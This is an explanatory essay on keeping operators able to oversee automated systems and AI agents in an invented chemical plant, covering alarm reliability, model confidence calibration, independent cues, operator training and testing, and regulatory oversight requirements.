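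Studies of different systems have put the reliability below which trust collapses at 90, 70 and 60 percent, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists. Trust depends heavily on whether people can predict the faults. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large constant error, and people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. Telling an operator that "the forecast is late when the back-up sensor is in use" may therefore help more than showing a lower reliability percentage.

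Lee and See advise designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and showing how past performance depends on the situation. Appearance can make trust less appropriate. In one study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See call their guidance tentative, and the theory describes how reliance goes wrong better than it predicts how much a particular display will improve reliance.

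### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is the simplest reliability problem that operators face every day. Suppose a program in the invented plant checks the cooling system and sounds an alarm when it detects a fault. A fault is present in 1 percent of checks. The alarm sounds in 95 percent of those checks and in 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
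|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are right. The supplier could still truthfully call the program 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 checks correctly. Most alarms are false because there are 99 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a true one.

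An alarm that is right 16 percent of the time is still informative, because it raises the probability of a fault from 1 to 16 percent, and silence lowers it to about 0.05 percent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes how a person should combine such a signal with their own observations. They should require less evidence of a fault after an alarm than when there is no alarm. Suppose that after an alarm the operator sees an odd water flow that is ten times as likely with a fault as without one, and that this observation is independent of whatever set off the alarm. The odds of a fault, which were 95 to 495 after the alarm alone, become 950 to 495, or a probability of about 66 percent.

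Responding to every alarm in the table, even without confirmation, is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary response (495/95), as it surely does if the fault could lead to a runaway reaction. But when most alarms are false, people tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as the *cry-wolf effect*. Underreliance also occurs without alarm fatigue. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments, people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it.

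### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested such alarms in a simplified simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Forty-four students calculated orders for chemicals while a program checked 100 containers of product, 30 of which were faulty. At each alert, the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. Each system gave 68 alerts, and all were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

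| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One warning level | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two warning levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Students with one warning level made fewer wrong decisions than those with the single alarm, and students with two made fewer still. The improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs. The groups missed about the same number of faulty containers, probably because students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings. About 6 of the 34 yellow warnings in the table concerned faulty containers. Ignoring them was sensible, because the students had been told how often each kind of alert was right and lost the same number of points for either kind of wrong decision. In a plant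 where missing a fault does far more harm than making a check, the same habit could be disastrous.

In an earlier experiment that Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, people responded to about 70 percent of single alarms, compared with 99 percent of red alarms and 31 percent of warnings. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, report that people did best with a likelihood alarm when they could check the alerts against the raw data. That advantage may depend on how easy the check is, because *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found no benefit over single alarms when checking became harder.

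A stricter single alarm might work better. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) included an alarm that sounded only on stronger evidence. People working with it missed the fewest critical events, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. A likely explanation is that people respond to an alarm that is usually right, which can outweigh the events it misses.

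*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports another exception, in which students searched X-ray images of baggage for forbidden items. When the aid was right 90 percent of the time, they did worse if it showed likelihood levels than if it showed only "danger" or "safe", and worse than the aid would have done alone. The extra levels may have led them to overrule good advice. The study had only six people at each level of reliability, so its result is a reason to test graded alarms before installing them but not enough reason to avoid them.

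In the invented plant, warning levels are most useful where an operator can check a yellow warning in a few seconds, for instance by looking at the water flow. A fault that is both dangerous and hard to check needs a single alarm and a fixed response.

### Pilots who saw an aid's confidence change

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which nine pilots flew in icing conditions without a decision aid, nine with a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine with a display that recommended an action. Pilots with either display did better than those without one when its information was correct, and worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with recommended actions and in unfamiliar icing conditions, a combination much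 like an ad hoc decision.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether a reliability cue would help. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a decision aid based on a neural network. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task.

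Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that experienced professionals can use a changing cue under time pressure. The reversals matter as much as the stalls because an operator who knows that the advice is unreliable will watch what happens after following it.

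The experiment supports displaying confidence that tracks the aid's actual accuracy. It gives no reason to expect a benefit from confidence that stays high when the aid is wrong, and pilots who had learned to follow such a display might do worse than pilots who knew only the aid's average accuracy.

### Why confidence fails in unfamiliar cases

A program calculates its confidence from what it has learned, so it has the least to go on in cases unlike those its designers built or trained it for. An invented forecast shows how the confidence can nevertheless be high. Suppose a program learns from past batches to estimate the probability *p* that a batch will fail from its heat output *x* in kilowatts, and the best fit is

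*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − 100)/10))

The past batches gave off between 80 and 120 kilowatts. The formula gives 50 percent at 100 kilowatts and 88 percent at 120. At 167 kilowatts, where the program has no data, it gives 99.9 percent. The formula simply continues the curve, so the program's confidence is highest where nobody has checked it. If the plant has just introduced a recipe that gives off its heat quickly and then settles down, the forecast could be completely wrong. More complicated models can make the same kind of mistake in ways that are harder to see.

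Engineers can adjust a program's confidence until it matches its success rate on past cases held back from training. This works for new cases that resemble the old ones. In the invented plant, 1,000 of every 1,004 past cases are routine, so the adjustment will make the confidence accurate for routine work but will barely reflect bad batches.

### The confidence that language models state

An AI agent built on a language model can state its confidence as a percentage when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this percentage is itself generated text, and argues that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. The paper advocates a different kind of model, but it also cites evidence that even informative self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar cases.

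Michael and colleagues measured the confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all the question sets, the models averaged 88 percent confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79 percent of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. When the margin was one year, their average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent.

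People show the same pattern, and one explanation applies to both. If confidence falls less than accuracy does when a task gets harder, overconfidence grows. In a plant, stated confidence is therefore likely to be most inflated in the cases left to operators.

On the lifespan test, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points across all difficulty levels, compared with 15 for the other six. Newer models may do even better. But official statistics on lifespans are plentiful, whereas no text describes how often an agent is right about foaming batches in a particular reactor.

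The confidence that small models state can give no indication of whether their answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on a personal device and found an average stated confidence of 98.8 percent on factual questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 47 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the strongest failures of small models came when their internal probabilities were spread over several answers but their text still expressed high confidence. Where a supplier gives access to those probabilities, they may be a better starting point for a cue, although they were also poorly calibrated.

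*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams, and answers with low stated uncertainty were right more than 90 percent of the time. Accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. Stated confidence can therefore be informative, at least when the task is familiar and has definite answers. *GRACE* (2025), which compared models with people answering the same quiz questions, found the models more overconfident when they were wrong and relatively underconfident when they were right.

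Readers add errors of their own. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in all the languages it studied. It also cites evidence that expressing a medium level of uncertainty can increase people's trust, so operators will not necessarily be more careful when an agent sounds less sure. People also attach different probabilities to the same phrase, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats the confidence a sentence conveys as a range of probabilities that readers might perceive. "The batch can probably be saved" might mean 60 percent to one shift leader and 85 percent to another. Giving a number removes that ambiguity but can suggest that somebody has measured the probability.

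Before a plant displays an agent's confidence, it should record that confidence and the outcome in many cases and check whether the two match. The 100 deliveries of raw material would provide enough cases within a year or two. The 4 bad batches are too few, so the display should leave out the confidence percentage for them.

### Four cues that do not depend on the program's confidence

A program's confidence is least reliable in unusual cases, so designers need cues from other sources. Four kinds of cue might look like this for the foaming batch in the invented control room.

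| Cue | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| Stated operating limits | "Tested for heat output of 80 to 120 kilowatts. Now 167." |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | "No recorded batch has had this combination of readings." |
| Independent second method | "Program: cooling reaches its limit in 40 minutes. Heat balance: 14 minutes." |
| Similar past cases | "Closest three batches: one saved with solvent, one lost after solvent, one dumped (outcome unknown)." |

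*Stated operating limits* take the least effort to provide, and operators can check them without understanding the program. They correspond to the information about purpose in Lee and See's account. Their weakness is that designers usually set a limit for each reading separately. A wide-open valve and a low heat output may each be within limits, but together they could mean that a filter has clogged.

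*Detection of unfamiliar inputs* can catch such combinations by measuring how far the present readings are from past ones. Let *a* and *b* be the distances of two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between them. One common measure of their combined distance *d* is

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose valve opening and heat output normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, *d* is about 2, which is unremarkable. If valve opening is two standard deviations above average and heat output is two below, *d* is about 9, although neither reading is extreme by itself.

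Like other alarms for rare events, such a detector may mostly flag harmless cases. If it flags 3 of the 4 bad batches and 2 percent of the 1,000 routine cases, only 3 of its 23 warnings concern a bad batch. The other 20 may be harmless novelties, such as a new supplier's material. The program can also be wrong about a familiar input, so the absence of a warning means only that the readings look normal.

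*An independent second method* checks the answer itself. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question about bad batches and are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 68 percent of cases and are right in 94 percent of those (0.64/0.68). If they share a thermometer whose faults make both of them wrong in 10 percent of cases, they are right in only 86 percent of the cases where they agree, even though each method is as accurate as before. A heat balance from the flow meter is a good check on a trained forecast because it uses different data and reasoning. Asking the same language model twice is a poor check because both answers can come from the same gap in what it learned.

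When the methods disagree, the operator learns that at least one is wrong but not which, so the display should show what each method assumes. In the table, the forecast of 40 minutes may be based on batches that heated up more slowly, and the operator can check that against tonight's trend.

*Similar past cases* suit poorly structured decisions best, because they show what people tried and what happened, and the operator can judge the resemblance using things that the program cannot measure. But a plant with 4 bad batches a year has only 40 cases after ten years, and the closest may not be very close. Usually nobody knows how a dumped batch would have turned out. Lee and See also cite research showing that people judge risks differently when they see vivid instances instead of percentages, so one dramatic failure could influence the operator more than several unremarkable successes. Showing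 the three closest cases by a fixed rule, with the count for the whole class beside them, at least prevents the program from selecting only cases that support its recommendation.

The plant could start with operating limits and a heat balance, since both use existing instruments and take seconds to read. It can add to its collection of past cases whenever a batch goes wrong. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is worth adding once engineers have tested how many false warnings it gives in an ordinary month.

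All four cues can fail to show the foam itself, because the plant has no sensor for it. If an operator sees, smells or hears something that the program has no reading for, they should treat the program's recommendation as untested, even if every cue on the screen looks normal.

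## Maintaining operators' knowledge and testing that it suffices

When a batch foams and no sensor detects it, the decision depends on what the operator knows. A plant can maintain that knowledge in four main ways, but the experiments supporting them lasted hours rather than years.

| Method | What it can maintain | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual control | Feel for the process; how much cooling is normal | A few more routine errors | Bainbridge's argument, without measurements |
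| Temporary return of an automated task | Attention to what the automation is doing | Extra work for some minutes | A laboratory experiment lasting 90 minutes |
| Simulator practice on known faults | Recognition of those faults; fast responses | The simulator, and time away from the plant | Training studies that Bainbridge cites |
| Training on unfamiliar problems | Diagnosis, and working out what to do | Preparation by instructors; slower progress at first | Two small experiments with pilots, who took the test the same day |

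### Working the process by hand

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She writes that if managers find the idea laughable, they have to provide a simulator.

Manual practice may cost less than managers expect. Suppose operators at the hypothetical reactor make 100 of the year's 1,000 temperature corrections by hand and get 2 percent of them wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the cooling system. The plant would then have 6.5 routine errors a year instead of 5. In the earlier comparison, a bad decision about a batch cost 50 times as much as a routine error. Leaving aside the operators' time, the practice would be worthwhile if it prevented one bad decision every 33 years.

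It is less clear how much practice is enough. If five crews shared 100 corrections a year, each would make 20. Those 20 scattered corrections would probably teach operators less than running one or two whole batches, because they need to see how the cooling changes from stage to stage. They should run these batches when the process is going well and the independent shutdown is active.

That restriction also means that they learn what a normal batch feels like but don't see a failing one, and that they learn nothing about the cooling controller while it is switched off.

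Operators may well welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on skill, which lets them know they could take over if necessary. The story shows that the operators wanted manual control, but not that it made them better at handling faults.

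### Giving a task back for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a much smaller amount of manual work. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, doing a tracking task and managing fuel while an automated function monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that function failed.

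In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had been too poor took it over. The remaining participants never did. All the groups noticed few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the 10 minutes of manual work, the first two groups noticed significantly more.

The experiment ended only about 40 minutes later, so the benefit may not have lasted until the next day. The researchers measured whether people noticed failures, but someone can notice a failure without knowing what to do about it. At the invented reactor, a short spell of manual cooling might help keep a crew alert during a long batch, but it would not replace training.

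Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly directs the practice to those who need it, but identifying them requires more automation failures than the invented plant has. Managers might want to create some, but Bainbridge advises against artificially increasing the failure rate because operators will stop trusting the automation. Having operators write down readings every hour doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

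### What a simulator can rehearse

According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator is adequate for teaching the basic behaviour of a process. At the invented plant, an office computer running the heat balance could show operators how the cooling valve opens while the temperature stays at 80 degrees. Training operators to react quickly and accurately requires a high-fidelity simulator, so before buying one, a plant should check whether any operator task still needs such reactions.

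Pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, but only those visible once the readings have settled. An operator recognises a bad batch by how its cooling changes over time, so learning to recognise one requires a simulator that shows those changes.

Rehearsal is most useful when a failure leaves no time to think. Operators can practise one response until it is almost automatic, which gives them a few minutes to find out what is wrong. This is safe only if somebody understands the possible failures well enough to know that the response suits all of them.

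Rehearsing known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, because it mainly teaches them to match a pattern of symptoms to a response. An unknown fault may match no pattern they have learned, or it may resemble a familiar fault with a different cause, as when the pipeline operators in the Michigan accident mistook a rupture for column separation. More practice with column separation might have led them to that diagnosis even faster.

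A longer list of faults doesn't solve this. Suppose the invented plant has 20 parts that can fail, and each failure looks different in each of the 5 stages of a batch. That makes 100 single faults and 950 pairs of faults. A crew that rehearsed 10 pairs a year would need 95 years to rehearse them all, and the list includes only faults that somebody thought of. Engineers can predict that some other faults could occur but don't know how the plant would behave, so they can't program a simulator to show them.

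Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. An instructor can choose a rare event the trainee doesn't know about, so the trainee has to solve the problem using the information available.

### Practice with unpredictable failures

A 2018 flight simulator experiment in Delft, the Netherlands, tested this idea. Twenty airline pilots flew a light twin-engine aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. In about half an hour, each practised six take-offs with an engine failure and eight low passes over the runway, four with an engine failure and four with a rudder failure.

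Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated almost identical runs one after another. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the kinds of run, varied the wind and the timing of the failures, and told the pilots before each new pair of runs only that something would go wrong.

The main test combined failures that none of the pilots had practised together. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. High power on only one side makes the aircraft roll at low speed. When their speed had dropped to the critical value, the pilots with unpredictable practice had the working engine at 19 percent throttle on average, compared with 56 percent for the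 others.

The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the failures in this test. They also did about equally well in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, a problem unrelated to their practice. The unpredictable runs therefore seem to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, but there is no sign that they taught a general ability to handle surprises. With ten pilots in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also made the practice both less predictable and more varied, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

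During practice, the pilots given unpredictable runs took longer to identify failures, so an instructor who judged the two programmes by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the wrong one.

### Finding the fault with a few hints

Unpredictable problems can also leave trainees unsure what to do. In 2024, researchers using the same simulator reported an experiment on how much help to give them. They taught 45 general-aviation pilots, in three groups of 15, to use an autopilot. The two hours of training included five failures, such as a blocked airspeed sensor, and each pilot flew every failure twice.

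Before the first attempt, one group of pilots learned what was wrong and how to respond. A second group had to work this out without help, and a third had to work it out with two hints, one to narrow down the cause and one to narrow down the solution. All three groups knew the solution before the second attempt. The pilots then flew six test scenarios, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised.

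| | Knew the solution first | Worked it out alone | Worked it out with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of failures diagnosed correctly | 49% | 51% | 74% |
| Median score on a knowledge test | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Median number of scenarios solved in time | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Pilots who had received hints were clearly better at diagnosis, but those who had worked alone were no better at it than those who had known the solution from the start. The differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant, so better diagnosis did not lead to more solved problems. Pilots who had worked alone or with hints took about two minutes on average to find a solution, compared with two and a half for those who had known the solution from the start. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the pilots who had worked alone were significantly faster.

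The researchers had expected exploration to help most with new failures, but they found no such pattern. The test also came right after the training, so nobody knows how much the pilots would have remembered a few months later. Still, hints are very easy to add to a session in which people already have to find a fault, and this is the best available reason to add them.

An instructor at the invented plant could switch the simulated controller to its back-up thermometer without telling the operator. After a minute, the instructor might give a first hint by asking which thermometer the controller is using. If the operator is still stuck, the instructor could suggest comparing the two temperature trends. The instructor would then explain the answer and run the problem again at another stage of the batch.

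The knowledge test could not distinguish groups that differed by about 25 percentage points in diagnosis. In Morris and Rouse's experiment with the simulated tanks, by contrast, groups that had clearly learned different things diagnosed unfamiliar faults equally well. Finding out whether operators can deal with a bad batch therefore requires watching them try.

### What official bodies ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how designers of nuclear plants divide work between people and automation. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) lists what reviewers should look for. The 2012 revision is guidance and is not legally binding.

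Its advice on task allocation includes familiar reasons to automate, such as a response time too short for people or a need for very precise control. Its reasons for leaving work with people are the need for their judgement, the need to keep them involved so that they can take over later, and the risk that they will otherwise get bored. Designers should count monitoring the automation and replacing it when it fails as part of the operator's work. They should also consider all of a person's tasks together, because allocations that are each justified can interfere with one another. This addresses Bainbridge's complaint about arbitrary collections of tasks, although designers still have to decide which collections are acceptable.

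Before a new design goes into use, the NRC expects crews to try it in realistic simulator scenarios. Some of these should involve tasks that detailed procedures do not define well. One example in the guidance is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. The clearest symptom is then missing, and the small changes in pressure and level could have other causes. Designers should not fill the test with familiar, well-structured scenarios or ones they expect to go well.

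To avoid overly favourable results, the NRC also wants the test run by people who have never worked on the design. The participants should be ordinary licensed operators, and the organisers should not pick crews known for good performance or train participants for the particular scenarios.

Participants should, however, have trained until their performance no longer changes much from one trial to the next. That is reasonable for judging a design, but the results then show what well-prepared crews can do. The same crews may do worse after three years of watching the automation. The guidance calls for periodic retraining and has a separate part on monitoring performance once the plant is running.

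Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system in much less detail. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

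Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. A company could install a good stop button without knowing whether its operators would recognise when to press it. The Act's duties apply in stages, so a plant has to check whether its system counts as high-risk and which date applies to it.

### A test for operators

The invented plant could test its operators with the following procedure, which uses several of the NRC's precautions.

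1. *Choose cases that no procedure covers.* Near misses and trouble at other plants are good sources. Someone who knows the automation well but does not train the crews should choose the cases and confirm that the manual does not settle them.
2. *Include cases where the automation is right and cases where it is wrong.* If its advice were always wrong, an operator who rejected everything would look like an expert. Wrong advice should have a realistic cause, such as a forecast based on the slower thermometer.
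3. *Test people who have worked with the automation for months.* A test at the end of a course mostly measures the course. The participants should be whole crews from the ordinary rota, including people who joined after the plant automated the cooling.
4. *Ask what the automation will do next.* Stop some cases partway through and ask, for example, what the valve will do in the five minutes after cold solvent goes in. Leave other cases uninterrupted, because a question can draw attention to something the operator would have missed.
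5. *Score the decision, the time and the reliance separately.* Before the test, experienced people should agree on which decisions are acceptable in each case, and there may be several. Compare the time taken with the time that the case allowed. For reliance, count how often the operator followed good advice and how often the operator rejected bad advice.
6. *Go through each case afterwards.* The crew's explanations help to show whether they had forgotten something, had never learned it, or had not seen it on the screen.

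A single total score would not show whether operators rely on the program too much or too little. Suppose the test has eight cases, four with good advice and four with bad, and operators only have to accept or reject the advice. An operator who accepts everything and one who rejects everything both score 4 out of 8. The first needs practice in checking advice, while the second needs to see where the program does well.

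Operators will probably do somewhat better in the test than at work, because they expect trouble and want to impress the observers. The NRC also notes that a test may lack the usual conflict between productivity and safety. The organisers could recreate some of that conflict by having the sales department phone to ask when the batch will be ready.

### How little eight cases can establish

If operators must decide at least 6 of the 8 cases correctly to pass, and the cases are independent and equally hard, an operator who would get 80 percent of all such cases right fails about 20 percent of the time. One who would get only 60 percent right passes about 32 percent of the time.

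With 40 cases and a pass mark of 28, these figures fall to about 4 and 13 percent. But if a case takes an hour, testing each operator would take a working week.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence that an operator knows enough. An operator who gets all 8 cases right could still have an error rate as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Only 4 of the cases contain bad advice, and an operator who rejects it all 4 times could still have an error rate as high as 53 percent on such cases. The same limit applied to the agent that was right about all 4 bad batches.

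If the five crews all work on the same 8 cases, the plant gets 40 decisions but learns very little about how its crews would handle a different case. Giving the crews different cases would cover more situations, but the scores would then depend partly on which crew got the harder cases, so managers could not use them to compare crews.

A small test of eight cases is a poor basis for certifying an operator, but it is much better at finding particular gaps in knowledge. If all five crews mistakenly say that a closing valve means the reaction is slowing, that is enough reason to change the training.

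### How scrutiny changes from task to task

An operator who passes a test may still approve bad advice months later. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how carefully people check an AI agent's work over several tasks. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

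After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did some additional checking in about 92 percent of these tasks both before and after, but they recognised the defects more often after the feedback.

People in this experiment therefore became better at scrutinising the agent's work, whereas the usual worry is that they become careless. But they had just learned that the agent's work could look right and be wrong, and one participant reported suspecting a trap in the questions. Operators don't get that warning if they never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

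Another comparison in the experiment suggests that the effect of a warning can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, people were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

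Knowledge of programming seems to have mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. People with more experience with agents did no better than people with less. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports maintaining people's knowledge of the work itself.

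### Warning signs in daily work

Suppose the invented plant lets an agent recommend what to do with each of the 100 deliveries of raw material a year, and operators approve or override its recommendations. A supervisor could look for these signs in the records:

- Operators approve recommendations faster than they used to, including those for unusual deliveries.
- Overrides disappear.
- Operators no longer open the trends and past cases behind a recommendation.
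- The reasons in the shift log repeat the agent's wording.
- Crews postpone their manual batches or cut them short.

Each sign can have a harmless explanation. Approvals may get faster because operators have learned to read the display, and overrides may disappear because the agent has improved. Suppose the agent gives a wrong recommendation for 3 percent of deliveries. A crew handles 20 deliveries a year, so it has a 54 percent chance of receiving no wrong recommendations in a year, in which case even a perfectly careful crew would have nothing to override.

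Speed is not a reliable sign of good checking either. In the programming experiment, people averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a silent defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Part of the difference may be the time spent repairing the defect. People who fixed defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A supervisor who counted clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful operators for disengaged ones. Eye movements and physiological measurements, such as heart rate, did not reliably indicate good checking.

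Operators' confidence is no better a guide. In 79 percent of the cases where participants missed a silent defect and gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

The signs are still worth collecting because a supervisor can use them to decide where to look. Someone who has not seen the operators' decisions could judge the deliveries again, about two a week at the invented plant. If operators approved all three of the year's wrong recommendations, they need help, even if they spent ten minutes on each. If the agent made no mistakes, the quick approvals did no harm that year, but the records can't show whether the operators would have caught a mistake. To find out, the plant has to give them wrong advice in the simulator.
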